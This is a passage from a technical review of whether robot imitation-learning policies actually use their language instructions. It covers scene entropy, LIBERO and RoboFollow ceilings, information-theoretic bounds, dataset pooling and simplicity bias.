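| Position | the cup on the left side | 13.8% | 90% | 100% |
| Size | the largest block | 0.96% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Shape | the round object | 0.67% | 90% | 90% |
| Order | the second cup from the left | 0.13% | 13.3% | 26.7% |

The high scores for names and colours are good evidence that the policy uses these words, because the image alone did not determine the target. Descriptions by order are the rarest, and the policy follows them worst by far. Weak grasping does not explain this, since the robot could follow the instruction without completing the grasp, and it had practised picking and placing more than any other skill.

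The cause may still be difficulty rather than rarity. To find the second cup from the left, a policy has to recognise a row of identical cups, start from the correct end and count. It can find a red fruit by checking each object separately. The robot also followed shape descriptions at least as well as size descriptions, even though shape descriptions were rarer in training. The scores for size also suggest that difficulty matters. When picking, the robot followed every instruction that asked for the largest, smallest or larger object, and failed only on some that asked for the medium one. "Medium" is rarer in the training data, but it also requires comparing an object with both a larger and a smaller one.

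A correlation across six kinds of description cannot separate these explanations, and the AgiBot team says that it establishes association rather than causation. It also cannot show whether the training data lacked the right words or the right recordings. A policy that rarely encountered "second from the left" may also have rarely encountered rows of identical cups. One could test this by relabelling existing recordings, so that "pick up the blue cup" became "pick up the second cup from the left" wherever that was true, and retraining the policy on otherwise identical data. If the policy then followed instructions about order much better, the wording would have been the problem.

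The team also found that, across 19 groups of physical skills, those with more hours of training data tended to have higher success rates, with a correlation of 0.80 after rescaling both quantities. Wiping had 824 hours and succeeded in 77 per cent of trials, while sweeping had 65 hours and succeeded in three per cent. Differences in difficulty may explain part of this, but the correlation still helps a team decide what to collect next. By the AgiBot team's count, people describing objects in photographs mention order in 2.6 per cent of their descriptions, about twenty times as often as the robot's training instructions do. Users are therefore likely to need instructions that mention order more often than the training data suggests.

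### Instructions without their scenes

Wanna and colleagues suggest that repetitive instructions may encourage memorisation, as duplicated text does in language models, but they trained no policies, so their audit does not test this. They also counted which verbs occur with which objects, which is relevant to whether a policy can follow new combinations.

The audit covers only the text, so a dataset with varied but incorrect labels could score well. Li, Deng and colleagues showed that such errors matter by having GPT-4.1 describe clips with and without the path of the hand drawn on the frames. The descriptions were less reliable without the path, and a model trained with them brought the predicted hand to within 11.7 centimetres of the target object on average, compared with 9.9 centimetres when the path was drawn. The hand started 20 centimetres away in both cases.

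An audit of text also cannot detect a scene–task correlation. The ten tasks in LIBERO's Goal suite share a scene, while most of the ten in Long each have their own. If someone swapped the two suites' instructions, each set would still get the same audit scores.

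## How much the scene reveals about the task

Detecting a scene–task correlation requires counting which tasks operators recorded in which scenes. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) summarize these counts as a single number, scene entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the task that remains once the scene is known. They used it to design a simulated benchmark in which the scene reveals little about the task, and calculated it for LIBERO as a comparison.

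### Calculating scene entropy

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and a choice among K equally likely tasks has log₂ K bits. Scene entropy averages this uncertainty over the scenes in a dataset:

$$H(T \mid S) = \sum_s p(s)\,H_s, \qquad H_s = \sum_t p_s(t)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p_s(t)}$$

Here p(s) is the share of all demonstrations that come from scene s, pₛ(t) is the share of that scene's demonstrations that show task t, and Hₛ is the uncertainty about the task within that scene. Guo and colleagues count tasks rather than sentences, so paraphrases do not raise the figure.

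The toy kitchen where operators recorded only "open the drawer" has a scene entropy of zero. The kitchen with four equally common tasks has a scene entropy of log₂ 4, or 2 bits, which is the earlier penalty of ln 4 in different units. A dataset with 200 demonstrations from each kitchen averages 1 bit. A dataset of a thousand kitchens, each with its own task, has a scene entropy of zero, although without seeing the kitchen there would be about 10 bits of uncertainty about the task.

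The balance between tasks matters as well as their number. Suppose 185 of the 200 demonstrations in the four-task kitchen showed the drawer and the other three tasks had five each. Scene entropy would fall from 2 bits to about 0.5.

In LIBERO's Spatial and Object suites, every task has its own scene, so both have zero. The ten tasks in Goal share one scene, which gives log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Lian and colleagues describe Long as having one task per scene, but Guo and colleagues find that two of its ten tasks share one, which gives 0.2 bits. Every task has 50 demonstrations, so the figure for all 40 tasks is

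$$\tfrac{10}{40}\log_2 10 + \tfrac{2}{40}\log_2 2 = 0.83 + 0.05 = 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

Nearly all of it comes from Goal. RoboFollow has 75 tasks, also with 50 demonstrations each, in six scenes. Four scenes have 16 tasks, one has seven and one has four:

$$\tfrac{64}{75}\log_2 16 + \tfrac{7}{75}\log_2 7 + \tfrac{4}{75}\log_2 4 = 3.78 \text{ bits}$$

The main text of the paper lists a fifth scene with 16 tasks, which would make 91 tasks in all. The appendix has the correct list.

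RoboFollow also has more tasks. Without knowledge of the scene, uncertainty about the task is 6.23 bits in RoboFollow and 5.32 bits in LIBERO. Knowing the scene removes 39 per cent of that uncertainty in RoboFollow and 83 per cent in LIBERO.

Only some of the remaining uncertainty affects the robot's first movement. One RoboFollow scene has blocks arranged around two balls and a cylinder, and its 16 tasks begin with only four combinations of arm and block. To start, the robot therefore needs the instruction to resolve about 2 of the 4 bits of uncertainty about the task. The other 2 matter after the grasp, when the robot must either stop or put the block in a particular place.

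Scene entropy also depends on which tasks operators recorded, and a scene may allow many more. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) found 59 further tasks that a robot could physically do in layouts from Spatial, Object and Goal without anyone moving the objects first. Some changed the object to pick up, and others changed where to put it. Spatial accounted for 28 of them. If operators recorded each of these 28 as often as each of the original ten, Spatial's scene entropy would rise from zero to at least log₂ (38/10), or 1.9 bits.

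### The ceiling for a policy that ignores language

Suppose K tasks share a scene and testers ask for each equally often. A policy that ignores the instruction behaves the same way whatever they ask for. Let qⱼ be the probability that it carries out task j. If it can complete only one task per trial, these probabilities add up to at most 1, and its success rate is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} q_j \le \frac{1}{K}$$

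The limit is the same whether a policy always performs one task or picks at random. Hou and Zhao built their benchmark around it. For the Goal suite the limit is ten per cent, and two groups that trained policies without instructions came very close to it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report 9.2 per cent in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, and Lian and colleagues report 9.8 per cent.

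A policy that ignores language can master only one task in each scene. If testers try every task equally often, its success rate is therefore at most the number of scenes divided by the number of tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scenes | Scene entropy | Ceiling without language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 10 | 10 | 0 bits | 100% |
| LIBERO Object | 10 | 10 | 0 bits | 100% |
| LIBERO Goal | 10 | 1 | 3.32 bits | 10% |
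| LIBERO Long | 10 | 9 | 0.20 bits | 90% |
| All four LIBERO suites | 40 | 30 | 0.88 bits | 75% |
| RoboFollow | 75 | 6 | 3.78 bits | 8% |

A policy could thus average 75 per cent across LIBERO's four suites without using a word of the instructions.

In any scene, a policy that ignores the instruction can score at most the share of the most requested task. In the kitchen with 185 drawer demonstrations, a policy that always opens the drawer would score 92.5 per cent if testers requested tasks in the same proportions as the recordings, but 25 per cent if they requested all four tasks equally often. Testing in the same proportions as the training data can therefore hide a policy's failure to use language.

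The derivation also assumes that a policy gets one attempt. LIBERO's simulator stops as soon as the goal conditions are met, so a policy that tried several tasks in turn could in principle beat the ceiling. RoboFollow discourages this by reserving 20 per cent of the score for doing nothing more after completing the task. The ceiling can also fail to hold when one task includes another. For example, a robot that puts a block behind a ball has also picked up the block, and a lenient test might count both tasks as complete.

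### Deciding what counts as the same scene

Both calculations require a rule for grouping demonstrations into scenes. Guo and colleagues group them by furniture, visible objects, the range of starting positions, and visible conditions such as whether a bowl is empty. Random shifts of a centimetre or two do not create a new scene. This grouping is practical in simulation, where the software sets all these properties.

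Researchers disagree even about how many scenes a dataset of real recordings contains. Walke and colleagues list 50 environments for RH20T and three for the RT-1 dataset, while Khazatsky and colleagues list seven scenes for RH20T and two for RT-1. Khazatsky and colleagues count a new scene only when the robot's workspace changes substantially, for example when someone wheels the robot to another corner of the kitchen. They don't count rearranged objects or a different tablecloth as a new scene.

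By that rule, LIBERO's Spatial suite would have one scene instead of ten, because its layouts put the same objects in different positions. Its scene entropy would rise from zero to 3.32 bits, although a policy could still recognise each layout from the image.

The effect on the RT-1 dataset is larger. With 744 instructions in two scenes, and equal numbers of demonstrations for each instruction, scene entropy would be at least log₂ 744 − log₂ 2, or 8.5 bits, more than twice RoboFollow's figure. But the collection software also specified how to rearrange the scene, so the objects on the counter may reveal much more about the task than the room does. For example, if the counter holds only a Pepsi can and a snack bar, few of the 744 instructions are possible.

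Merging scenes never lowers scene entropy, so splitting them never raises it. Splitting scenes too finely makes the measure useless. No two photographs are identical, so a rule that required exact matches would put each demonstration in its own scene. Each scene would then have only one task, and scene entropy would be zero even for the four-task kitchen.

Grouping by image similarity avoids that extreme, but the result depends on the network that compares the images and on how similar two images must be to count as the same scene. A network that is insensitive to small objects might group kitchens with and without a carrot, even though the carrot could identify the task. The most relevant grouping for imitation learning would separate two scenes only if a policy could learn to tell them apart and still do so in new images, which cannot be determined from a list of rooms.

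### Tasks per scene in BridgeData V2 and DROID

BridgeData V2 and DROID were both meant to include several tasks in each scene. Neither paper reports how many tasks each scene had, but the collection rules give some idea.

BridgeData V2 has 24 environments and more than 100 objects, and most of the data comes from seven toy kitchens. Each environment has about 2,100 human demonstrations on average, enough for many different tasks. But operators changed the objects and camera positions every 50 demonstrations, so the dataset should contain about 1,000 distinct arrangements. The 50 demonstrations in one arrangement could show between one and 50 tasks, so scene entropy could be anywhere from zero to 5.6 bits.

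The low end is unlikely because Walke and colleagues let operators perform any feasible task. Leaving the objects where they ended up probably also helped, since an operator who had just put the carrot in the pot could not record that task again without taking the carrot out. But this practice also makes the starting image more informative, because a policy that sees the carrot already in the pot can rule out that task without the instruction. The design supports the claim that policies must use the instruction, but Walke and colleagues did not measure how much the first image reveals about the task.

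DROID's rules make a stronger case because software drew each task at random from the operator's list for that scene. The starting image should therefore not reveal which task came next, unless the operator rearranged something to make the task possible. Eight tasks drawn equally often would leave about 3 bits of uncertainty about the task. Khazatsky and colleagues encouraged operators to choose cluttered scenes with several interesting tasks, but they do not report how long the lists were. Their figure of 86 tasks is the number of different verbs in the whole dataset.

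The software occasionally prompted operators to move a camera or change the lights in the middle of a mixed run of tasks, so the new angle or lighting should not reveal the task either. A camera angle would be a clue if operators moved the camera each time they switched tasks.

DROID's count of 564 scenes depends on how its recordings were grouped. The system created a new scene number whenever an operator reported moving the robot or the external cameras, which produced 2,080 numbers. Khazatsky and colleagues then merged those that showed the same workspace, looking for duplicates among recordings from the same robot, laboratory and building. Merging raised the average from about 37 demonstrations per scene to 135. The 20 scenes with the most demonstrations average 368. For the same recordings, scene entropy would be lower or unchanged if calculated from the original scene numbers instead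 of the merged scenes.

### Separate clusters in Open X-Embodiment

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a method that needs no scene labels to analyse 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, a selection used to train several well-known policies. For each demonstration, they passed the first image through two pretrained vision networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and joined the outputs into one list of numbers. They encoded the instructions with a third network, CLIP.

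They then scored how similar two images, or two instructions, are with e^(−t‖u−v‖²), where u and v are the lists of numbers. Identical items score 1, and the score falls towards zero as they move apart. A larger t makes it fall faster. The diversity of a sub-dataset is the inverse of the average similarity between its members:

$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{u,v}\left[e^{-t\lVert u-v\rVert^2}\right]}$$

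The score is roughly a count of distinct kinds of image. If all the images are identical, the score is 1. If they form five equally large groups, with identical images within each group and the groups far apart, two randomly chosen images match one time in five and the score is 5. A second score, disparity, applies the same calculation to pairs drawn from different sub-datasets, so a higher value means the sub-datasets are further apart.

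The sub-datasets were far less diverse in both images and instructions than collections such as ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and even DROID was less diverse by several orders of magnitude. ImageNet is a harsh comparison because it contains animals, vehicles and landscapes that no kitchen robot will encounter. The separation between sub-datasets matters more here. They formed distinct clusters with very little overlap on a two-dimensional map of the image features, while the ordinary image datasets were mixed together.

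Maps of this kind can exaggerate gaps, but the disparity scores also show gaps between the robot sub-datasets. The sub-datasets were further apart than the ordinary image datasets when t was large, so that only near matches counted, and closer together when t was small. Most of them show a robot at an indoor table, so they look broadly alike, but an image from one rarely has a close match in another.

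The instructions hardly overlapped either. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 occurred in more than one sub-dataset, and only 13 of the 351 pairs of sub-datasets (3.7 per cent) shared any task. Xing and colleagues appear to count each wording as a task, so "pick up the carrot" and "take the carrot" would count as different tasks. Language Table probably supplies most of the total, since Wanna and colleagues counted more than 127,000 distinct instructions in it. The instructions were fairly similar in meaning across sub-datasets, since picking, placing, opening and closing recur in most of them.

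A policy that can recognise the sub-dataset from the image has already narrowed down the task. Most sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks, which leaves at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, of uncertainty about the task, even if nothing else in the image helps. This may not hold for most demonstrations, because some of the largest sub-datasets have many more tasks.

The two scores do not measure scene–task correlation within a sub-dataset, because they treat images and instructions separately. Varied images make the instruction less necessary only when they vary with the task. LIBERO's Goal suite would probably score low on image diversity, since its ten tasks share a scene, but a policy still needs the instruction to select the right task. Language Table is similar. Its board always holds the same few blocks, which gives a policy little help in guessing which one to push. Khazatsky and colleagues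 left it out when they trained on Open X-Embodiment data, partly because its layouts and tasks were repetitive.

Xing and colleagues give examples of scenes that reveal the task and scenes that do not. In CMU Stretch, the scenes and tasks change together, so the scene identifies the task. In Berkeley AutoLab UR5, people moving around the laboratory changed the background over time, and some of these changes coincided with a change of task. A scene label that recorded only the table and the objects would miss that clue. In Language Table, the lighting changed occasionally, but independently of the task. These examples show that real data contains incidental clues to the task, but not how common such clues are across the 27 sub-datasets.

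### The missing estimate for real data

There appears to be no direct estimate of scene entropy for a real robot dataset, and no measurement of how well a model predicts the instruction from the first image of real demonstrations. Several papers instead assume that the image leaves little uncertainty about the instruction. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* assumes this uncertainty is below some small constant, without giving a value, and *APT* makes the same assumption. Lian and colleagues put it at approximately zero when operators repeat one task in a fixed scene.

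An image nearly determines the instruction only if similar images rarely occur with different instructions. Both *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* and *APT* instead infer that most images nearly determine the instruction because a demonstration contains many images but only one instruction. This does not follow, since the four-task kitchen also has many images for each instruction, and its opening image still leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the instruction. The assumption is more plausible for images from later in a demonstration, when the arm is already moving toward an object.

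*APT* gives the example of a visible drawer, which makes it very likely that the task is to open or close it. If so, the drawer's starting position usually shows which of the two it is. But in a BridgeData V2 kitchen, a drawer can stay in view while the operator moves food and utensils.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from simulation. Chen and colleagues trained a small policy together with a classifier that identifies the task, and measured the classifier's accuracy on the first image of each trial. In the full policy, however, the instruction influences which visual features reach the classifier, so the classifier could be correct even if the image alone does not reveal the task. Their results without instructions are easier to interpret. Removing the instructions slightly improved the success rate on RoboTwin 2.0, which has 50 tasks, so the images there must identify the task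 nearly every time.

Estimating how much the scene reveals about the task in BridgeData V2 or DROID would not require a robot. Researchers could train a classifier to predict the task from a demonstration's first image, then test it on held-out demonstrations. If q is the probability the classifier gives to the correct task, the average of −log₂ q over those demonstrations is an upper limit, apart from sampling error, on the uncertainty about the task that remains once a policy has the image. Researchers would first have to merge different wordings of the same task, because otherwise the average would include uncertainty about whether an annotator wrote "open the drawer" or "pull the drawer open".

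The classifier's score would also depend on which demonstrations were used to test it. If they came from the same recording sessions as the training images, the classifier could use the lighting and camera angle, just as a policy can during training. Only clues that carry over to other settings would help with demonstrations from new sessions. A much higher score on the same sessions than on new ones would mean that the recordings contain many clues that identify the task but are useless in a new kitchen.

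## Why imitation learning can drop the instruction

A policy can gain little from the instruction when the image leaves little uncertainty about the task. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, *APT* and Lian and colleagues all start from the same inequality, which sets an upper limit on that gain. When the limit is low, a policy loses little by ignoring the instruction, but whether a trained policy does ignore it depends on which cues neural networks tend to learn.

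### An upper limit on what the instruction is worth

Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the demonstrator's action. Behavioural cloning penalises a policy by −log π(a | v, ℓ), averaged over the data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the lowest possible average is the conditional entropy H(a | v, ℓ), the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows both the image and the instruction. Without the instruction, the lowest possible average is H(a | v). The difference between the two is the conditional mutual information:

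$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell)$$

It measures how much the instruction reveals about the action beyond what the image already reveals. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much the action reveals about the instruction:

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v, a) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The last step holds because H(ℓ | v, a), the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who also knows the action, cannot be negative. Watching the robot move cannot remove more uncertainty about the instruction than the image left. If the image leaves at most ε bits, then

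$$H(a \mid v, \ell) \le H(a \mid v) \le H(a \mid v, \ell) + \varepsilon$$

The best policy without instructions therefore has a loss at most ε higher than the best policy with them.

Suppose 90 per cent of demonstrations come from scenes with one task and 10 per cent from scenes with two equally common tasks, and each task has a single instruction. After the first image, the uncertainty about the task is 0 bits in the first group and 1 bit in the second, for an average of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 bits per demonstration. The instruction can therefore lower the average loss only slightly, by at most 0.1 bits. Yet a policy that ignores the instruction succeeds at most half the time in the two-task scenes if testers request both tasks equally often.

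This limit applies to the log penalty. Under the squared-distance score that some groups use, the error from ignoring the instruction also depends on how far apart the movements are. If the first movements for the two tasks end 10 centimetres apart, the best guess without the instruction is the midpoint, 5 centimetres from each. That adds 25 square centimetres to the error in the two-task scenes, but only 2.5 on average over the whole dataset.

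The limit also assumes unlimited data. In a finite dataset no two images are identical, so a large enough network could memorise the action for each image and reach a very low training loss without instructions, even in the four-task kitchen. The limit therefore applies only to images the network has not memorised.

Lian and colleagues make the same argument with Bayes' rule, which splits the ideal policy into two factors:

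$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) = p(a \mid v) \times \frac{p(\ell \mid a, v)}{p(\ell \mid v)}$$

The first factor is the probability of an action in this scene, regardless of the instruction. The second adjusts that probability according to how well the action fits the instruction. If the image alone predicts the instruction, the second factor equals one and the policy reduces to p(a | v). Lian and colleagues call this information collapse. They and *When Vision Overrides Language* call the resulting behaviour a vision shortcut, in which the policy picks its action from visual cues that happen to correlate with the task.

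Training gives no preference to a policy that follows the instruction, but such a policy can fit the recordings as well as one that ignores it, as in the drawer-only kitchen. Lian and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that information collapse prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image captures.

### Why more wordings do not help

H(ℓ | v) includes uncertainty about the wording as well as the task. If a scene has only one task and annotators describe it with eight equally common sentences, such as "open the drawer" and "pull the drawer out", the image leaves log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about the instruction. But the operator opens the drawer the same way whichever sentence the annotators choose, so the actual gain, I(a;ℓ | v), is zero even though the inequality allows up to 3 bits.

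Counting tasks instead of sentences gives a tighter limit. If each sentence names exactly one task T, the uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$H(\ell \mid v) = H(T \mid v) + H(\ell \mid T, v)$$

An instruction ℓ conveys a task T and a choice among paraphrases. If that choice is unrelated to how the robot moves, only the task can help predict the action, so I(a;ℓ | v) is at most H(T | v), which is scene entropy with the image in place of the scene label. Detailed instructions like those in *FineVLA* are an exception, because they also help predict the movement within a task.

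*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* recommends "sufficiently diverse" language annotations to keep a model from falling into the shortcut. Annotations that name different tasks in similar scenes would do this, provided the recordings show those tasks. Paraphrases might help a policy that already uses the instruction cope with unfamiliar wording, but they would not prevent the shortcut.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* and *APT* both attribute policies' neglect of instructions to an imbalance in the data, where each demonstration has many frames but only one instruction.

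The imbalance between frames and instructions cannot be the root cause, because recording at ten frames a second instead of five would double it without changing how well the opening image predicts the task. The LIBERO results are evidence against it too. All LIBERO suites pair many frames with one instruction, but the policy that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions failed only in the Goal suite, where ten tasks share a scene.

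### Before and after the robot commits to a task

The number of frames does matter in another way, because the instruction is useful in only some of them. Let hₜ stand for everything recorded up to step t: all the images so far and all the actions before the current one. At step t, the instruction can lower the loss by I(aₜ;ℓ | hₜ). By the chain rule for mutual information, these gains add up to no more than the uncertainty left by the first image, x₀:

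$$\sum_t I(a_t;\ell \mid h_t) \le H(\ell \mid x_0)$$

An action that depends on the instruction also reveals information about it, so the policy can't gain that same information from the instruction again later. This result is derived mathematically, not measured from a dataset, and it assumes the log penalty and a policy with access to all earlier images and actions.

In the four-task kitchen, the instruction provides a total of 2 bits per demonstration. If the four movements can be told apart from the first step, it provides all 2 bits there and nothing afterwards. Averaged over 29 steps, the mean length of a labelled demonstration in Language Table, that is 0.07 bits per step. The dataset with 0.1 bits per demonstration would average about 0.003 bits per step. A higher frame rate makes the steps where the instruction helps a smaller share of the data, but it doesn't change the limit on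 the total gain.

The steps where the instruction helps can come later in a task, as in the RoboFollow tasks that separate only after the grasp. A policy that sees only the current image may also need the instruction for longer, because a single image does not always show where the hand is heading. For such a policy, the limit applies to each step separately, so the total gain can exceed the uncertainty left by the first image.

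Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) also argue in *ReSteer* that language is informative for only a small part of each demonstration. They tested three VLAs on LIBERO's Goal suite, where each succeeded in more than 90 per cent of ordinary trials. When they replaced the instruction with one for another task at various points during a trial, the robot completed the new task in 25 per cent of trials with OpenVLA-OFT, 30 per cent with MolmoAct and 40 per cent with π0.5. Switches worked mainly near the beginning of the original task and failed more often as it progressed.

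A policy may fail to switch tasks for reasons other than ignoring the new instruction. For example, its training data may include no demonstration of a robot putting down a bowl it is already holding and opening a drawer instead. Chen, Tian and colleagues therefore also sampled each policy's actions from the same state under different instructions and estimated how much the instruction changed them. Policies whose actions changed less tended to switch less successfully. The correlation between this estimate and the switch success rate was 0.74 across models and training variants, and exceeded 0.9 among variants of π0.5.

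Their real-robot results suggest that the success of a mid-task switch depends on whether the tasks have separated yet, not simply on how much time has passed. They trained π0.5 on ordinary demonstrations of four kitchen tasks. Two of these began with picking up the same bowl, which then went on a shelf in one task and in a sink in the other. When the robot was already carrying the bowl to the shelf, a switch to the sink succeeded 80 per cent of the time. When it was still reaching for a tea bag, a switch to the bowl succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, although this came earlier in the task. In the demonstrations, a bowl in the gripper could go to either destination, whereas a gripper approaching the tea bag always went on to pick it up. The reported rates are all multiples of 20 per cent, which suggests few trials per switch, so the comparison is tentative.

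*DeRail* (2026) investigates which part of the image keeps a policy doing its original task after the instruction changes. When the researchers changed the instruction to "remain still" partway through a reach for a bowl, the policy often carried on. They then removed everything from view except the robot and the bowl. The early manipulation behaviour still appeared in 16 or 17 of 20 starting configurations, depending on the measure, compared with all 20 under the original instruction. When they instead hid the robot and froze the wrist camera's image, the arm moved but no longer interacted with the bowl in the same way.

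The main cue was therefore the arm's position relative to the bowl, as one would expect if a reach in progress reveals the task. But robot demonstrations rarely show a robot doing nothing, so the policy may have had no chance to learn what "remain still" meant. Switching to another familiar task, as in *ReSteer*, is a fairer test.

### How pooling datasets creates a correlation

Combining two datasets can create a correlation that neither has on its own. If one laboratory films only carrots, always from the left, and another films only spoons, always from the right, the camera angle perfectly predicts the object in the pooled data.

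Xing and colleagues analyse this with two sub-datasets of equal size. Each has a factor u that matters for the task, such as the target object and its instruction, and an incidental factor w, such as the camera angle. The two factors are independent within each sub-dataset. Xing and colleagues measure their correlation in the pooled data with normalised mutual information, 2I(u;w) / (H(u) + H(w)), which is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

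Their first proposition covers sub-datasets that have no tasks and no camera angles in common. The score is then

$$\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where C is the sum of four entropies, those of u and w in each sub-dataset. If each sub-dataset has one task and one angle, C is 0 and the score is 1. If each has two equally common tasks and two equally common angles, every entropy is 1 bit, C is 4 and the score is one half.

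The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, because the angle always reveals which of the two sub-datasets a demonstration came from, but the remaining uncertainty differs. With two tasks in each sub-dataset, the pool has four tasks, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so a policy that recognises the angle still needs another bit from the instruction.

C can also rise without making the instruction more useful. If each sub-dataset has one task and four equally common angles, C is again 4 and the score is again one half, but the angle still determines the task. More angles may make the shortcut harder to learn, though the formula does not capture this. H(u | w), the uncertainty about the task given the angle, is a better measure for instruction following. It is 0 in this example and 1 bit when each sub-dataset has two tasks and two angles.

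The second proposition allows the sub-datasets to overlap. It puts the score at no more than

$$\frac{4-K}{C+4-K}$$

where K measures the overlap. To get K, Xing and colleagues take the share of each sub-dataset's demonstrations that show a task found in both, do the same for camera angles, and add the four shares. K therefore runs from 0 to 4. With C at 4, raising K from 0 to 2 lowers the limit from one half to one third, and raising it to 4 brings the limit to zero.

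The proof works only if the shared tasks and angles are equally common in both sub-datasets. Suppose both contain tasks A and B and angles 1 and 2, and task and angle are independent within each. Task A and angle 1 each account for 90 per cent of demonstrations in the first sub-dataset, while task B and angle 2 each account for 90 per cent in the second. Both sub-datasets contain the same tasks and angles, so the proposition implies a score of zero. The actual score is 0.32, because 82 per cent of the pooled demonstrations from angle 1 show task A.

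To remove the correlation, laboratories must therefore match both the list and the proportions for either camera angles or tasks. If they use the same camera angles in the same proportions, knowing the angle does not help predict the task, even if they have no tasks in common. Open X-Embodiment, with its separate clusters and few shared tasks, is closer to the case without overlap.

### Why a small gain may go unused

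None of this establishes that a trained policy will ignore the instruction. A gain of 0.1 bits still lowers the loss, so the policy with the lowest possible loss uses the instruction wherever it helps. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* doesn't address this. It argues that a vision-only policy is simpler and nearly as good, and concludes that training ends up there. That conclusion needs a premise that neither paper proves, though *APT* states it more openly: gradient descent, which adjusts the network in small steps to reduce its loss, favours the simpler solution when the action expert starts from random values.

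The small value of ε is also an assumption, and the three papers are not independent support for it. Lian and colleagues cite *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* for this assumption, and *APT* has several of the same authors. In a scene with eight equally likely tasks, the same inequality would allow a gain of 3 bits, so there would be little reason to expect a shortcut.

Evidence that networks can settle on one simple cue and disregard others comes mostly from outside robotics. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on artificial data with several features that predicted the label. In one dataset, a single threshold on the simplest feature separated the classes, while each of the other features required several thresholds because the classes alternated in bands. The networks did no better than chance when the researchers scrambled the simple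 feature, but still separated the classes perfectly when all the complex features were scrambled instead. Increasing the number of complex features made no difference.

A policy may neglect the instruction because it needs the image anyway. To open a drawer, for example, it must use the image to find the handle, and the visual features that locate the handle also show that there is a drawer to open. Learning to use the instruction as well would then improve its predictions very little. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments on artificial data do not test it. It is more convincing than the idea that an image is a simpler cue than an instruction. That idea is not obvious, because each of RT-1's few hundred instructions is identical every time it occurs, whereas images of the same task vary in layout and lighting.

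In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial datasets, where features are easy to define. They define the bias rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. Their result offers only indirect support here, because a VLA is far larger and starts from pretrained weights.

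Research on networks with several kinds of input more closely matches the case of a robot policy that receives images and an instruction. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) proposes that such networks come to rely on the input they learn from fastest. It tests this by cutting the connections between two branches of a network, so that each has only one input, and measuring how much accuracy changes. A much larger change in one branch than in the other indicates that the network uses the two inputs unevenly. *Modality Competition* (2022) provides a theory of how competition between inputs during training can make a network that processes them separately and combines them late perform worse than the best single-input network.

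A network may learn the less useful input first. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) analyses networks whose weights start near zero. They first reach a stage in which they use only one input, and later a better solution that uses both. The statistics of the data determine which input comes first, regardless of which one reduces the loss more. In the paper's toy example, the network first learns the input that brings the smaller improvement.

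On this account, a network that ignores the instruction could learn to use it with longer training. But that learning has to be driven by the remaining reduction in loss, which in robot data may be a few thousandths of a bit per example. The analysis also applies only partly to VLAs, because their language and vision components are already trained. The action expert usually starts from random values, which is why *APT* concentrates on it.

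Xing and colleagues suggest why a model trained on pooled robot data might rely on images before instructions. In a linear model trained with squared error, the first update to an input's weight depends on how strongly that input covaries with the action, so doubling the distance between two sub-datasets' images roughly doubles the update for the image. In Open X-Embodiment, the images of different sub-datasets are further apart than their instructions, so the model would begin by relying on vision. But this result depends on how the inputs are scaled, and doubling every number that represents the instruction would also speed up learning from language. The analysis also covers only the first training step of a model much simpler than a VLA.

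*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) examines another shortcut, in which the instruction influences the arm directly instead of helping the policy find the named object in the image. The problem becomes apparent when the object is moved. This behaviour is likely when several tasks share a scene but the objects hardly move, as in LIBERO's Goal suite, because each instruction then goes with a nearly fixed movement. Recording several tasks in a scene encourages a policy to distinguish the instructions, but does not by itself encourage it to connect the word "bowl" with a bowl.

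### Mistaking an effect for a cause

A policy can also predict demonstrations accurately by relying on an effect of the demonstrator's own actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking in the recordings, a policy trained on them may learn to brake only when the light is on. When that policy drives, a pedestrian in the road does not turn the light on, so the car fails to brake. A policy that cannot see the dashboard has to learn to brake for the pedestrian instead.

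De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by giving policies the previous action as an input in several control tasks and video games. In Pong, the policy with this input predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. They also cite earlier driving experiments in a realistic video game. A policy that received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error than one that did not (0.83 against 0.99) but averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

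Held-out demonstrations contain the same misleading cue, so they cannot expose this kind of mistake, and a VLA's low loss on them is not evidence that it uses instructions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) argues that the previous action is an especially common source of confusion in policies that see a history of observations, and calls this the copycat problem.

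The arm's position in the middle of a reach is like the brake light. It results from the operator's earlier choice of task and predicts the next action very well. Suppose someone asks for the carrot in a kitchen where the policy has mostly learned to open the drawer, and the arm's first few movements drift towards the drawer handle. Each new image then looks more like a drawer demonstration, which makes the next movement towards the handle more likely. An error in the few steps where the instruction matters could therefore determine the rest of the trial.

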